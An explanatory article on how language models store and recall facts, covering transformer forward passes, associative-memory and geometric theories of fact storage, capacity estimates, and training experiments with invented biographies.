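# How language models recall facts, and how that differs from looking them up and from human memory

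## What happens when a model completes "The capital of Jamaica is"

A language model is a computer program that takes text and computes how likely each item in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Given the words "The capital of Jamaica is", nearly any current model ranks "Kingston" as the most likely. It does this through arithmetic on the prompt and its weights (or parameters), a very large set of numbers that were fixed during training, rather than by consulting a list of capitals. Producing a fact from the weights alone is called factual recall, and the learned link from Jamaica and "capital" to Kingston is called a factual association.

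In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues ran an early systematic test of how well language models recall facts. They turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ____", and counted how often a model ranked the right word first. The best of their models, which had not been trained to answer questions, did about as well as a database that conventional software had extracted from text.

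### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the model's computation, from input text to output probabilities. The steps are much the same in all transformers. The sizes below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes a model that anyone can download.

The first step cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This model has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Common words usually get one token each, so suppose the prompt becomes the five tokens "The", "capital", "of", "Jamaica" and "is". Each token selects a row from a table of learned vectors, each 2,880 numbers long. At this point the vector for "Jamaica" is the same in every sentence that contains the token.

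The five vectors then go through 36 layers. No layer replaces a vector. Each computes something and adds the result, so that every token position carries a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer as two additions (leaving aside a rescaling step before each):

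x ← x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Attention heads carry information from one position to another; nothing else in the network does. Each layer here has 64. For the position of "is", a head compares that position's vector with the vectors at all positions so far, converts the results into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the vectors in those proportions after multiplying them by a weight matrix of its own:

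head output at position i = Σ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W, summed over all positions j ≤ i

Here aᵢⱼ is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j, and W is the head's matrix. The condition j ≤ i means that a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so the vector over "Jamaica" can take in "capital of", but nothing from "Jamaica" can reach the vector over "capital".

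The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, also "feed-forward layer") works on one position at a time:

MLP(x) = g(x · W_in) · W_out

W_in compares the vector with many patterns at once, the function g suppresses most of the weak matches, and W_out converts what remains into a vector to add back. Theories of fact storage start by treating the patterns as keys and the added vectors as values. In gpt-oss-120b, the MLP layers hold 114.71 billion of the 116.83 billion weights. Only about 5 billion of the model's weights are used to process any one token, because a small selector switches on 4 of the 128 blocks in each MLP layer. In most models, the MLPs hold a smaller share of the weights. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, estimates that attention heads in a typical transformer have about half as many weights as the MLPs. Their size makes the MLP layers the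 obvious place to look for stored facts, but it doesn't prove that facts are stored there.

After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at "is" to predict the next token. A second table turns that vector's 2,880 numbers into 201,088 scores, one per token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. A lead of 5 points makes one token about 148 times as probable as another. If "Kingston" leads by that much, the program running the network will nearly always pick it, append it to the text and repeat the computation for the next token. A name like Port-au-Prince, which is probably several tokens long, takes several passes.

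The model therefore has to move information about Jamaica from that word's position to the position of "is". *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) traces this process in GPT-2 small, an old model with 12 layers. Two attention heads move the country's name to the last position, where it becomes noticeable at layer 9. At layer 10, the capital's name becomes more prominent there than the country's.

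Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, found a related order in four newer models of roughly 3 to 8 billion weights. He replaced the vector at the last position of one prompt with the vector from another prompt. In the middle layers, a vector from a prompt about the language of France could change the answer to "The capital of France is" to "French", while a vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan hardly ever changed it to "Tokyo". Swaps that changed the country began to work reliably only 10 to 16 layers after swaps that changed what was asked about it. Information about the country was already available at the country's own name, since swapping the vector there changed the answer in 90 to 100 per cent of cases from the early layers on. This suggests that the last position encodes that the answer is a capital before it encodes which one. Agarwal used short fill-in-the-blank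 prompts, and he claims only the order, not the particular layer numbers.

Each component only adds to the running total, so the final score for "Kingston" is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues show how to split it into a contribution from each head and each MLP layer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that some heads draw on the subject and raise the scores of words connected with it, whatever the question is, while others draw mainly on the relation. For the Jamaica prompt, this would mean that some heads favour words connected with Jamaica and others favour capitals. Both would raise the score of "Kingston", so no single component would need to contain the whole answer.

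### How training sets the weights

Before training, a model's weights and guesses are random. During training, it reads text and predicts each next token. *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis* (2023) gives a similar example to the one here, in which a model can learn from enough text that "Berlin" is the most probable token after "the capital of Germany is".

Suppose the training text contains "The capital of Jamaica is Kingston", and the partly trained model gives "Kingston" a probability of 0.02. The training program computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 3.9 here and would be about 0.1 if the probability were 0.9. It then calculates which direction each weight used in the prediction should move to lower the penalty, and moves it slightly that way. The next passage, which may be about an unrelated subject, changes many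 of the same weights again. The program repeats this process throughout training, which for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b covered trillions of tokens.

Training teaches the model to predict the next token of the text, whether or not the text is true, and doesn't mark any sentence as a fact worth keeping. A model trained only on books from the 1850s would learn "Spanish Town", which was the capital until 1872.

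The result is a 60.8 GiB file of matrices. The word "Jamaica" appears, at most, in the list that assigns numbers to tokens, and no line reads "Jamaica, capital, Kingston". The file holds something closer to a disposition, which Beckmann illustrates with Michael Jordan. One direction in the vector space stands for his name and another for playing basketball. The weights connect them, so a vector that enters the MLP layer pointing in the first direction comes out with some of the second added. This connection exists even when the model isn't processing anything about Jordan, and it can be false.

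In the simplest case, a single weight could make such a link. Real models pack more features into a vector than it has dimensions (superposition), so each link is spread over many weights and each weight is part of many links. Beckmann also concedes that his description is not the only one that fits the mathematics. Any such matrix multiplication can be described equally well as recalling stored associations or as combining input features into new ones. We therefore need experiments on trained models to decide whether something counts as a "stored fact".

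### Three routes to the same sentence

With the bare prompt, the model can only get "Kingston" from its weights. Capitals are easy to recall this way. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave "The capital of X is" to 31 models and found that those with 1.4 billion weights or more completed it correctly for at least 85 per cent of countries. Book authors were harder, and several of the smaller models recalled none.

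If the prompt begins with a sentence from a travel guide, such as "Kingston, the capital of Jamaica, lies on a natural harbour," the model may give the same completion, but its attention heads can now copy "Kingston" from the earlier text. The model still uses its weights to find the match, but the fact itself is in the prompt. *Tasklets* (2026), a set of small tests for model designs, isolates this ability with arbitrary symbols. A key may go with the value 2 in one sequence and with 8 in the next, so no fixed association in the weights could give the right answer to both.

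The third route is a search tool. The training data of gpt-oss-120b ends in June 2024, and OpenAI also trained the model to use a browser. The model generates a search request, ordinary software carries it out, and the text of the page goes into the prompt. After that, the third route is the same as the second. Lewis, Perez and colleagues built an influential early version in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A search component picked passages from 21 million pieces of Wikipedia, and the system joined each passage to the question. They called the weights of the text generator "parametric memory" and the Wikipedia index "non-parametric memory".

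Retrieval means taking a fact from text available at the time, either in the prompt or in a searched document. The literature uses the terms inconsistently. *Tasklets* uses "recall" for reading from the prompt and "memorisation" for drawing on the weights, while many papers use "retrieving" for taking a fact from the weights. The distinction matters more than the labels because the two routes fail differently. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final may keep naming Argentina as world champions from its weights, and a sentence in the prompt about Spain's victory can correct that without changing the weights.

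An answer alone doesn't show whether a model recalled it from its weights or found it in a retrieved passage, and the model may have done both. Lewis and colleagues tested a system that retrieves passages on a set of real search-engine questions. When none of the passages it found contained the answer, it still answered 11.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Those answers must have come from the weights, perhaps helped by hints in the passages.

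Testers can measure each route separately by controlling what the model is given. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models of that year on questions without tools, on questions with a search tool and on answers that had to stick to a supplied document. Without tools, GPT-5 got 55.8 per cent right and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6. With search, the gap almost closed, with GPT-5 at 77.7 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus at 73.2. A model's standing on one route is therefore a poor guide to its standing on another. The scores are weak evidence about which route is better in general, because the question sets differ and accuracy figures do not separate wrong answers from declined ones.

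A database query for (Jamaica, capital, ?) finds a row that somebody entered and returns its last field, or returns nothing if no such row exists. A person who says "Kingston" is also recalling it, and may or may not remember where they learned it.

### What counts as a fact

Most researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Jamaica, capital, Kingston). Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in the object in a sentence that gave the subject and relation. Triples are easy to count and to test by the thousand, and Wikidata, the public database behind Wikipedia, contains an enormous number of them.

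A triple also leaves out information such as dates. (Jamaica, capital, Spanish Town) was correct for more than three centuries, and nothing in the triple shows that it no longer is. Wikidata handles this with qualifiers, extra fields attached to a statement, which *Machine Knowledge* (2020) illustrates with the wedding and divorce dates on an entry for a spouse. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (Falquet and Aljalbout, 2026) reports that about 20 per cent of the 1.6 billion statements in a January 2025 copy of the database had at least one qualifier. Some qualifiers only add detail, but others restrict a statement to a period or place, or mark it as uncertain, and dropping those changes what the statement means.

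A bare triple handles disputes poorly too. States disagree about the capital of Israel, but the triple can name only one city. *Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata* (2019) explains that Wikidata can also rank one statement above another and has separate entries for "unknown value" and "no value". The first fits a capital nobody has identified, and the second fits a territory that has none.

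Some questions have several right answers. *BEAR* (2024), a paper on testing models for such facts, distinguishes one-to-one relations like "has capital" from many-to-one relations (many countries share an official language) and many-to-many relations such as "shares a border with". Petroni and colleagues got very poor results on some many-to-many relations. Even capitals are not strictly one-to-one. Bolivia's constitution names Sucre as the capital, but the government sits in La Paz, so a test that accepts only one answer will mark the other as an error.

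Wikidata gives each place its own identifier, whereas a model outputs the token "Kingston", which could also refer to a city in Ontario. Tests of recall usually compare strings, which is weaker evidence that the answer refers to the right city than a matching identifier would be.

One forward pass doesn't show whether the weights link Jamaica to Kingston in any sentence or only after familiar wording. It also doesn't show which layers hold the link or what in the prompt triggers it. A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because the model may lack the fact or may store it but fail to retrieve it. Calderon and Yona (2026) argue in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* that retrieval failure increasingly explains the strongest models' errors. Even if the weights hold nothing about a country's capital, softmax produces probabilities that add up to 1, so some token still ranks highest.

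## Theory: how a weight matrix can hold facts, and how many

One matrix can hold many facts in the same set of numbers. Teuvo Kohonen and others described such memories in 1972, and most theories of how language models store facts still start from them. Each fact is represented as a pair of vectors, a key and a value. Given the key, the matrix outputs the value. In a matrix that holds only capitals, for example, the key could stand for Jamaica and the value for Kingston.

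### One matrix, two capitals

To store a pair, multiply every number in the value v by every number in the key k. The result is a grid of numbers, written v kᵀ. Adding up the grids for all the pairs gives a linear associative memory:

W = Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

To recall a fact, multiply W by a query vector q:

W q = Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

The term kᵢ · q is a dot product: multiply the two vectors position by position and add up the results. For vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. As Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, explain, the output is a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the query. ("Hebbian" refers to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between nerve cells that are active together.) If the query is itself one of the stored keys, the output is

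W kⱼ = vⱼ + Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the right value and the rest is interference. If all the keys are perpendicular, the interference is zero and the memory makes no errors, as *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) points out.

Let the key for Jamaica be (1, 0) and the key for Cuba be (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6. Let the values for Kingston and Havana be perpendicular. If W holds both facts at equal strength, the Jamaica key returns 1.0 times the Kingston value plus 0.6 times the Havana value. Kingston still has the higher score, so the interference doesn't change the answer.

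Now suppose training has written the Jamaica fact at a strength of only 0.5. The same key returns 0.5 Kingston and 0.6 Havana, so the model wrongly completes the sentence with "Havana", even though the matrix still holds the right fact. Asking about Cuba wouldn't reveal the problem, because the Cuba key returns 1.0 Havana and only 0.3 Kingston. We should expect unequal strengths, because *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) shows that gradient descent, the standard training method, produces weighted sums of key-value products much like this one.

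There are other ways to fill the matrix besides the plain sum. If Kingston is (1, 0) and Havana is (0, 1), a matrix with the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) returns exactly Kingston for Jamaica and exactly Havana for Cuba. With more keys than dimensions, a matrix generally can't return exact answers for all of them, so Kohonen chose the matrix with the smallest total error. Recall in a language model doesn't need to be exact, because the right value only has to score higher than the others.

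### Superposition

Superposition is possible because a d-dimensional space can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates it with five features and two dimensions. When the features were usually present, a small trained network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, and corners further apart have a dot product of −0.81. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats the positive overlaps as the harmful ones, because they can switch on a feature that isn't there. ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, can remove the effect of the negative overlaps. According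 to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the overlaps grow as more features are packed in.

Rare features are easy to pack this way because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, they interfere only when several are present at once. Stored facts lack this advantage because the sum for W q includes every pair in the matrix. The Cuba pair adds some Havana to the answer about Jamaica even if nobody has mentioned Cuba, so a linear memory needs keys that are close to perpendicular.

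### How many facts fit

With perpendicular keys, a d-by-d weight matrix holds d facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that random, slightly overlapping keys allow many more. The plain sum can hold N facts as long as d² is larger than N times a power of log N. Since the matrix has d² weights, the number of facts it can hold grows almost in proportion to the number of weights.

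Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for large matrices with random keys and values:

d² = 2 n log n

Here n is the number of facts and log is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from a rough argument. The right value gets a score of about 1, while each wrong value gets a random score around 0, with a typical size of √n / d. The highest of n such scores is about √(2 log n) times the typical size. Recall starts to fail when this highest wrong score reaches 1, so setting √(2 n log n) / d equal to 1 gives the formula.

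A square matrix as wide as the vectors in gpt-oss-120b has 8.3 million weights. The formula gives it a capacity of roughly 330,000 facts, compared with 2,880 for perpendicular keys. The 330,000 figure is only a rough guide, because real keys aren't random and the formula becomes exact only as d grows without limit.

How many facts the matrix can hold also depends on how it is filled. Barnfield and colleagues proved that the plain sum works when d² is above 8 n log n, four times the minimum. To reach the minimum, they used the plain sum for most facts and reserved a small block of dimensions to correct the ones it got wrong. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same limit with methods from statistical physics and compared the best matrix with the plain sum. The plain sum gives some right answers much higher scores than they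 need and leaves others too low. The best matrix scores each right answer just above its strongest competitor, so a matrix filled to its limit would tolerate little imprecision in the query.

Beyond the limit, no matrix can put every right answer first. Barnfield and colleagues show that a matrix can still place right answers near the top of the ranking, which could be enough if a later layer refines the choice.

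### What an MLP adds

The nonlinear function between an MLP layer's two matrices can shrink the interference. The construction by Nichani and colleagues weights each stored value by a power of the overlap between keys. Squaring, for example, reduces the overlap between Jamaica and Cuba from 0.6 to 0.36. With the Jamaica fact at half strength, the output would then be 0.5 Kingston and 0.36 Havana, so the model would answer correctly. An MLP with m hidden units has 2md weights, and the number of facts it can hold is again nearly proportional to the number of weights.

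Nichani and colleagues then extended their analysis from single matrices to a one-layer transformer. Each prompt contained a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens, and the model had to produce the matching answer. They proved that either the attention weights or the MLP weights, if there were enough of them, could hold all the facts. Without an MLP, the model relies on the additive pattern that *Summing Up the Facts* reports in trained models. The right answer gets the highest total score because it fits both the subject and the relation.

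Their experiments agreed with the proofs. Across many model shapes, the number of facts a trained model could hold rose in proportion to its total number of weights, and attention weights could partly substitute for MLP weights. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes attention as short-term memory for the prompt and MLPs as long-term memory. That is a reasonable first approximation, but attention heads also have fixed weights, which can store facts too.

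Nichani and colleagues also analysed how a simplified model learns such facts. If there are many more subjects than relations, it first learns to respond to the relation alone, and only later to use the subject as well. When prompted for the capital of France in the first stage, it outputs a random capital. The proof assumes simplified attention and perpendicular vectors, but a small model with ordinary attention and random vectors went through a similar stage.

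Researchers at Stanford University calculated the weights of fact-storing MLPs directly. They wanted to explain why trained language models seem to store facts using close to the fewest weights possible. That minimum is about F log F weights for F facts with F possible answers, because picking one answer out of F takes about log F bits.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, build an MLP with two parts. The first turns each key into a short code of about log F numbers, and the second expands the code into a vector that gives the right value the highest score. This construction reaches the best rate if the values are well spread out. Crowded values need more weights, and a measure of crowding accurately predicted the size required, including for MLPs trained in the ordinary way. The trained MLPs needed about a twentieth as many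 weights as the constructed ones to store the same facts.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler method. They fill the input matrices with random numbers, pass each key through them, and build the output matrix by multiplying each value by its transformed key and summing the products. This is Kohonen's formula with the overlaps approximately squared. The method also reaches the F log F rate for evenly spread keys and values, but its most efficient variant needs 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained MLP.

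A transformer's attention heads deliver only an approximate key, and in tests by Garcia and colleagues the error grew with the number of irrelevant tokens in the prompt. The right value therefore has to score clearly higher than the others. Dugan and colleagues found that spacing out the values lets an MLP hold more facts, but also makes it more sensitive to small errors in its input and harder for the transformer to use. Similarly, the matrix that returned Kingston and Havana exactly can magnify an error in the query about 1.6 times, compared with 1.3 times for the plain sum.

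In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan and colleagues had to modify a transformer before it would use a constructed MLP. They removed the residual connections so that information couldn't bypass the MLP, and they fixed some of the attention weights so that the attention heads couldn't store the facts instead. Real language models have no such restrictions. The constructions show that an MLP can store facts efficiently, but they don't show what share of its facts an unrestricted model would store there.

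Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under a mild technical condition, any MLP can be rewritten exactly as a memory of this kind. The result applies even to an MLP that handles punctuation, so it can't show that a trained MLP stores facts such as the capitals of countries.

### Facts in the subject's vector

These constructions all take the key vector for Jamaica as given, but in ordinary training it changes along with the rest of the model. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that models tend to learn vectors whose arrangement reflects how the things they represent are related, even when trained only on isolated facts.

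*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) developed this into an alternative theory of recall. In this account, the vector for Jamaica already contains its attributes. In the simplest layout, the vector is a row of blocks, with codes for Kingston in the first, English in the second and the Jamaican dollar in the third. The relation "capital" determines which block the MLP lets through. Because the MLP works as a selector, it needs no information about Jamaica.

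They proved that a one-layer transformer of this type can handle N subjects and R relations with vectors of length

d = O(R log N)

So d grows at most in proportion to R log N. There are R blocks, and each needs about log N numbers to distinguish N possible answers. Going from a thousand subjects to a million would only double the required d. The MLP can be equally narrow.

The facts still take up about as much space. The model needs a separate vector of about R log N numbers for each of the N subjects. A Stanford-style MLP would need about as many weights to store the same NR facts, and Ravfogel and colleagues also say that the total parameter count is similar. But storing the facts in the subject vectors instead of the MLP can save computation, because looking up a subject reads one row of a table, while an ordinary MLP uses all its weights for every token.

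They tested the theory with 4,096 subjects, up to 16 relations and randomly assigned answers. With 16 relations, the model learned all 65,536 facts once its vectors were 128 numbers long. When they froze the subject vectors at random values, so that only the other weights could learn, the model needed vectors 512 numbers long. The MLP's two matrices have about 131,000 weights at the smaller size and 2.1 million at the larger one. So when training can't put the facts into the subject vectors, the rest of the network has to be much bigger.

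Their most direct test was to give a trained model new facts without changing its MLP. For each relation, they fitted a linear map that read the answer off the subject's vector. Then they froze the model, assigned new random answers to all the subjects, and used the maps to calculate subject vectors that would contain the new answers. The frozen MLP got a substantial share of the new facts right with no further training. If the MLP had been storing the old facts, it should have scored near chance. In a model trained with frozen random vectors, the same procedure did score near chance.

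Garcia and colleagues had run roughly the reverse experiment. They trained a one-layer transformer on statements about books and their authors, with a fixed MLP that already held the facts. When they swapped in an MLP with one tenth of the facts changed, the model's answers changed to match, and the other facts stayed almost entirely intact. The two experiments suggest that where a fact is stored depends heavily on which parts of the model were free to learn it, rather than being fixed by the transformer design.

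The theories also predict different mistakes. In the Jamaica and Cuba example, interference produced the capital of the wrong country. In the geometric account, a model with too little room should mix up the blocks inside one subject's vector and output "English" as Jamaica's capital. Ravfogel and colleagues found this pattern in models that were too small. With vectors of 48 numbers, the model got 59 per cent of the facts right, and 84 per cent of its errors were other attributes of the right subject. With frozen vectors and similar accuracy, 39 per cent of errors were of this kind.

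They liken these errors to a language model confusing one capital with another. The comparison seems doubtful, because naming the wrong country's capital means getting the relation right and the subject wrong. Answers that belonged to a closely related subject made up only about 3 per cent of the errors in that model. Their test also drew the answers to all relations from the same pool, whereas in real language a capital and a language are different kinds of thing, which may help a real model keep them apart.

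The geometric theory also covers questions that chain several facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?". To answer in a single pass, a model needs either a very wide MLP or a subject vector that contains the answer to every possible chain, and the number of chains multiplies with each step. If the model writes out the intermediate answer, it can look up that person's vector and continue. In tests with 16 relations, small models that did this got nearly every four-step question right, while models that had to answer directly did much worse.

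### From one layer to a trained model

A construction proves that a certain arrangement of weights would work, but not that training finds it. Training clearly finds something better than the Stanford recipes, since it needs fewer weights. Measuring how many facts a model can hold won't show which theory describes trained models, because both predict that the number grows roughly in proportion to the total number of weights.

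Impossibility proofs carry over to large models more easily, because some of them apply to any design. Nichani and colleagues showed that storing N random facts with M equally likely answers takes at least N log₂ M bits in any model. This limit rules out very little for large models. At 12 bits per fact, the minimum for 4,096 possible answers, the 60.8 GiB file of gpt-oss-120b would have room for about 43 billion facts. Real facts can also take less space than random ones, because a model that has learned which languages people speak in the Caribbean needs fewer extra bits to store Jamaica's.

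The geometric construction is hard to apply literally to a model as large as gpt-oss-120b. It stores the facts in the table of token vectors, which holds only about half a per cent of that model's weights. Each row of the table also represents a single token, while many people and places have names several tokens long. Ravfogel and colleagues expect that in real models the attributes may instead build up in the middle layers. They found signs of this in five language models with up to about 14 billion weights. They could often recover a person's attributes by applying a simple linear map to the vector at the last token of the name. This worked less well on the vectors that enter the first layer, and best about 50 to 80 per cent of the way through the network.

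This evidence is only correlational, and it fits a combination of the two theories. Early MLP layers could use the name "Jamaica" as a key and add Kingston, English and other attributes to its vector. Later layers would then only have to select the capital. The facts would be stored in the weights of the early MLPs, as in the associative-memory theory. The vector for "Jamaica" would carry them only while the model processes the prompt.

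## Training experiments: how a fact gets into the weights

Nobody knows how many times a commercial model's training text states that Kingston is the capital of Jamaica, or in how many wordings. A correct answer to a quiz question might come from an article about Jamaica or from a copy of the same quiz. Researchers avoid this problem by training models on invented facts. If a made-up person called Anya Briar Forger appears only in their training text, they know every sentence that could have taught a model her birthday.

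### Facts a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created 100,000 fictional people for *Physics of Language Models*. A program gave each person a unique name and drew a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. Each person worked in the city where their employer had its headquarters. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, picking each sentence from about 50 templates.

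Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone. They then trained the models further (fine-tuning) on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the models on questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the original training data but who did not appear in any of the fine-tuning questions.

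When each person had only one biography and its sentences always came in the same order, a model could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. A larger model failed too, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Accuracy was highest for birth dates, at 33 per cent, and these always came straight after the name.

Training on five biographies per person, each with new wording and shuffled sentences, raised the score to 96.6 per cent. Five wordings with the sentences in a fixed order gave only 41 per cent, and five shuffles of the same sentences gave 70 per cent.

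To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from the model's internal vectors. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier could hardly ever identify the employer until the word just before it. The model had learned the employer as the continuation of all the earlier text, much as a person may recall a line of a song only by singing the lines before it. In terms of the associative-memory theory, the key was the whole preceding text, but a question supplies only the name. When the wording and order vary, the name is the only thing that reliably comes before the employer, so it becomes the key. In the model trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could read nearly all the details as soon as the name appeared.

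Mixing the questions into the original training, instead of saving them for afterwards, also helped, giving 86.6 per cent even with one biography per person. Adding 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each raised the score for people with only one from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although their own biographies hadn't changed. Adding general English text didn't have this effect. A model may therefore recall the capital of a rarely mentioned country more easily because it has read about better-known capitals in many wordings. Even with varied wording, a model that can go from a name to a fact often can't go from the fact to the name (the "reversal curse").

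### Two bits per weight

Random facts also make it possible to measure how much a model has learned. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a birth city drawn from 200 carries about 7.6 bits. All of one person's details carry 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, a later part of the same series, used the probabilities a model gave to the right answers to calculate how many of these bits it had learned:

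capacity ratio = (bits learned about names + bits learned about details) / number of weights

Storage peaked at about 2 bits per weight in models with 1 million to 500 million weights, and no model exceeded 2.3. Their depth and width made little difference. The biographies of a million people contain about 55 million bits, including the names, so a model with about 30 million weights could learn them almost perfectly.

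Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and at most about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training tokens and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph.

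The models used 16-bit numbers during training. Rounding the weights to 8 bits afterwards barely reduced the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

The previous section put an upper limit of about 43 billion facts on the file of gpt-oss-120b, at 12 bits per fact. If each weight held 2 bits of factual information, the limit would be about 19 billion. However, the file uses only about 4.5 bits to store each weight, and if each weight held 0.7 bits of factual information, the limit would be just under 7 billion. Both figures are rough, because the largest model behind the 2-bit estimate was over 200 times smaller than gpt-oss-120b, and a better compression method might lose less information.

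Models with no MLP layers also came close to 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures, which agrees with the proof by Nichani and colleagues that attention weights can store facts. After 100 exposures, removing the MLPs cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Together, these results suggest that MLPs make facts quicker to learn, but they don't show where a model with both kinds of layer stores them.

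Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual capacity to estimate the size of closed models, cites Morris and colleagues, who measured the memorisation of training data and found about 3.6 bits per weight. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes. At 2 bits per weight, a trillion weights could hold over 1,000 bits for each of Wikidata's 1.6 billion statements, far more than a typical statement should need. Allen-Zhu and Li, by contrast, believe that 7 billion weights could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The gap probably arises because a model can hold more after ideal training than it learns from a given number of passes.

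### A small gain from each reading

The models in these experiments were trained on little besides biographies. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, instead added invented facts to the training data of an ordinary language model. They used OLMo, whose developers have published its training data and copies of the model saved during training. The researchers resumed training from three of these copies, saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted 120 passages on subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars.

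The researchers trained the model on some passages once, on some ten times in identical words, and on some ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 training steps between repetitions. After every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to a missing phrase in three kinds of sentence: one copied from the passage, one paraphrased from it, and one that required combining several statements.

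The probability jumped after each reading and then declined. The share of the gain that remained, R, followed a simple rule:

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a · log(t₂ / t₁)

Here t is the number of steps since the peak after the last reading, and a is the rate of forgetting. Each doubling of t therefore removes about the same share of the gain. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the formula is logarithmic. For the copy trained on 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 for sentences from passages repeated word for word, and 0.21 when the model had read paraphrases. Exact repetition produced bigger gains at first, but after 2,000 steps the two methods were at a similar level.

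Under this rule, the gain disappears completely after a finite time. Chang and colleagues suggest that this creates a "learnability threshold". If a fact appears too rarely, the model loses each gain before the next reading, and longer training doesn't help. This could explain why models are poor at obscure facts. It remains a hypothesis, because the threshold comes from extending a fitted line well beyond the measurements, and the researchers expect it to vary between types of fact.

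The 7-billion-weight version of OLMo gained more from each reading than the 1-billion-weight version, but it gained no more per reading after training on 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion. Longer training seems to help mainly because the model sees facts repeatedly, rather than because it gets better at learning them.

### From any capital to the right one

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked a model with 44 million weights from the start of training. They trained it on biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, and tested it on each person using only wordings it hadn't seen for that person. For comparison, they calculated the best score possible for a model that knew how common each answer was but nothing about individuals.

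The model quickly reached that score, then stopped improving for a long time before it began to learn facts about particular people. This matches the first stage in the analysis by Nichani and colleagues, when a model answers with a random capital. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people the model had to learn about.

An experiment with attention showed that the model was still changing during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns (the shares of attention that each position gives to the others) at different points in training, and trained new models from scratch with these patterns imposed on them. Models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, because they focused more on words such as "was born in" and less on the name.

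The proposed explanation is that training corrects the weights by sending an error signal back from the wrong answer. Until attention links the answer to the name, most of that signal reaches irrelevant words, so the MLP layers can't easily associate the answer with the right person.

Uneven data shortened the plateau, since a few frequently mentioned people were enough for the model to develop the right attention patterns. But the model then learned facts about everyone else more slowly, which may partly explain the celebrity effect. Training on a small group first and then on everybody shortened the plateau without this slowdown. The model began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in its training data at the same time as it began to learn facts. Fine-tuning it on new people quickly damaged what it had learned about the old ones.

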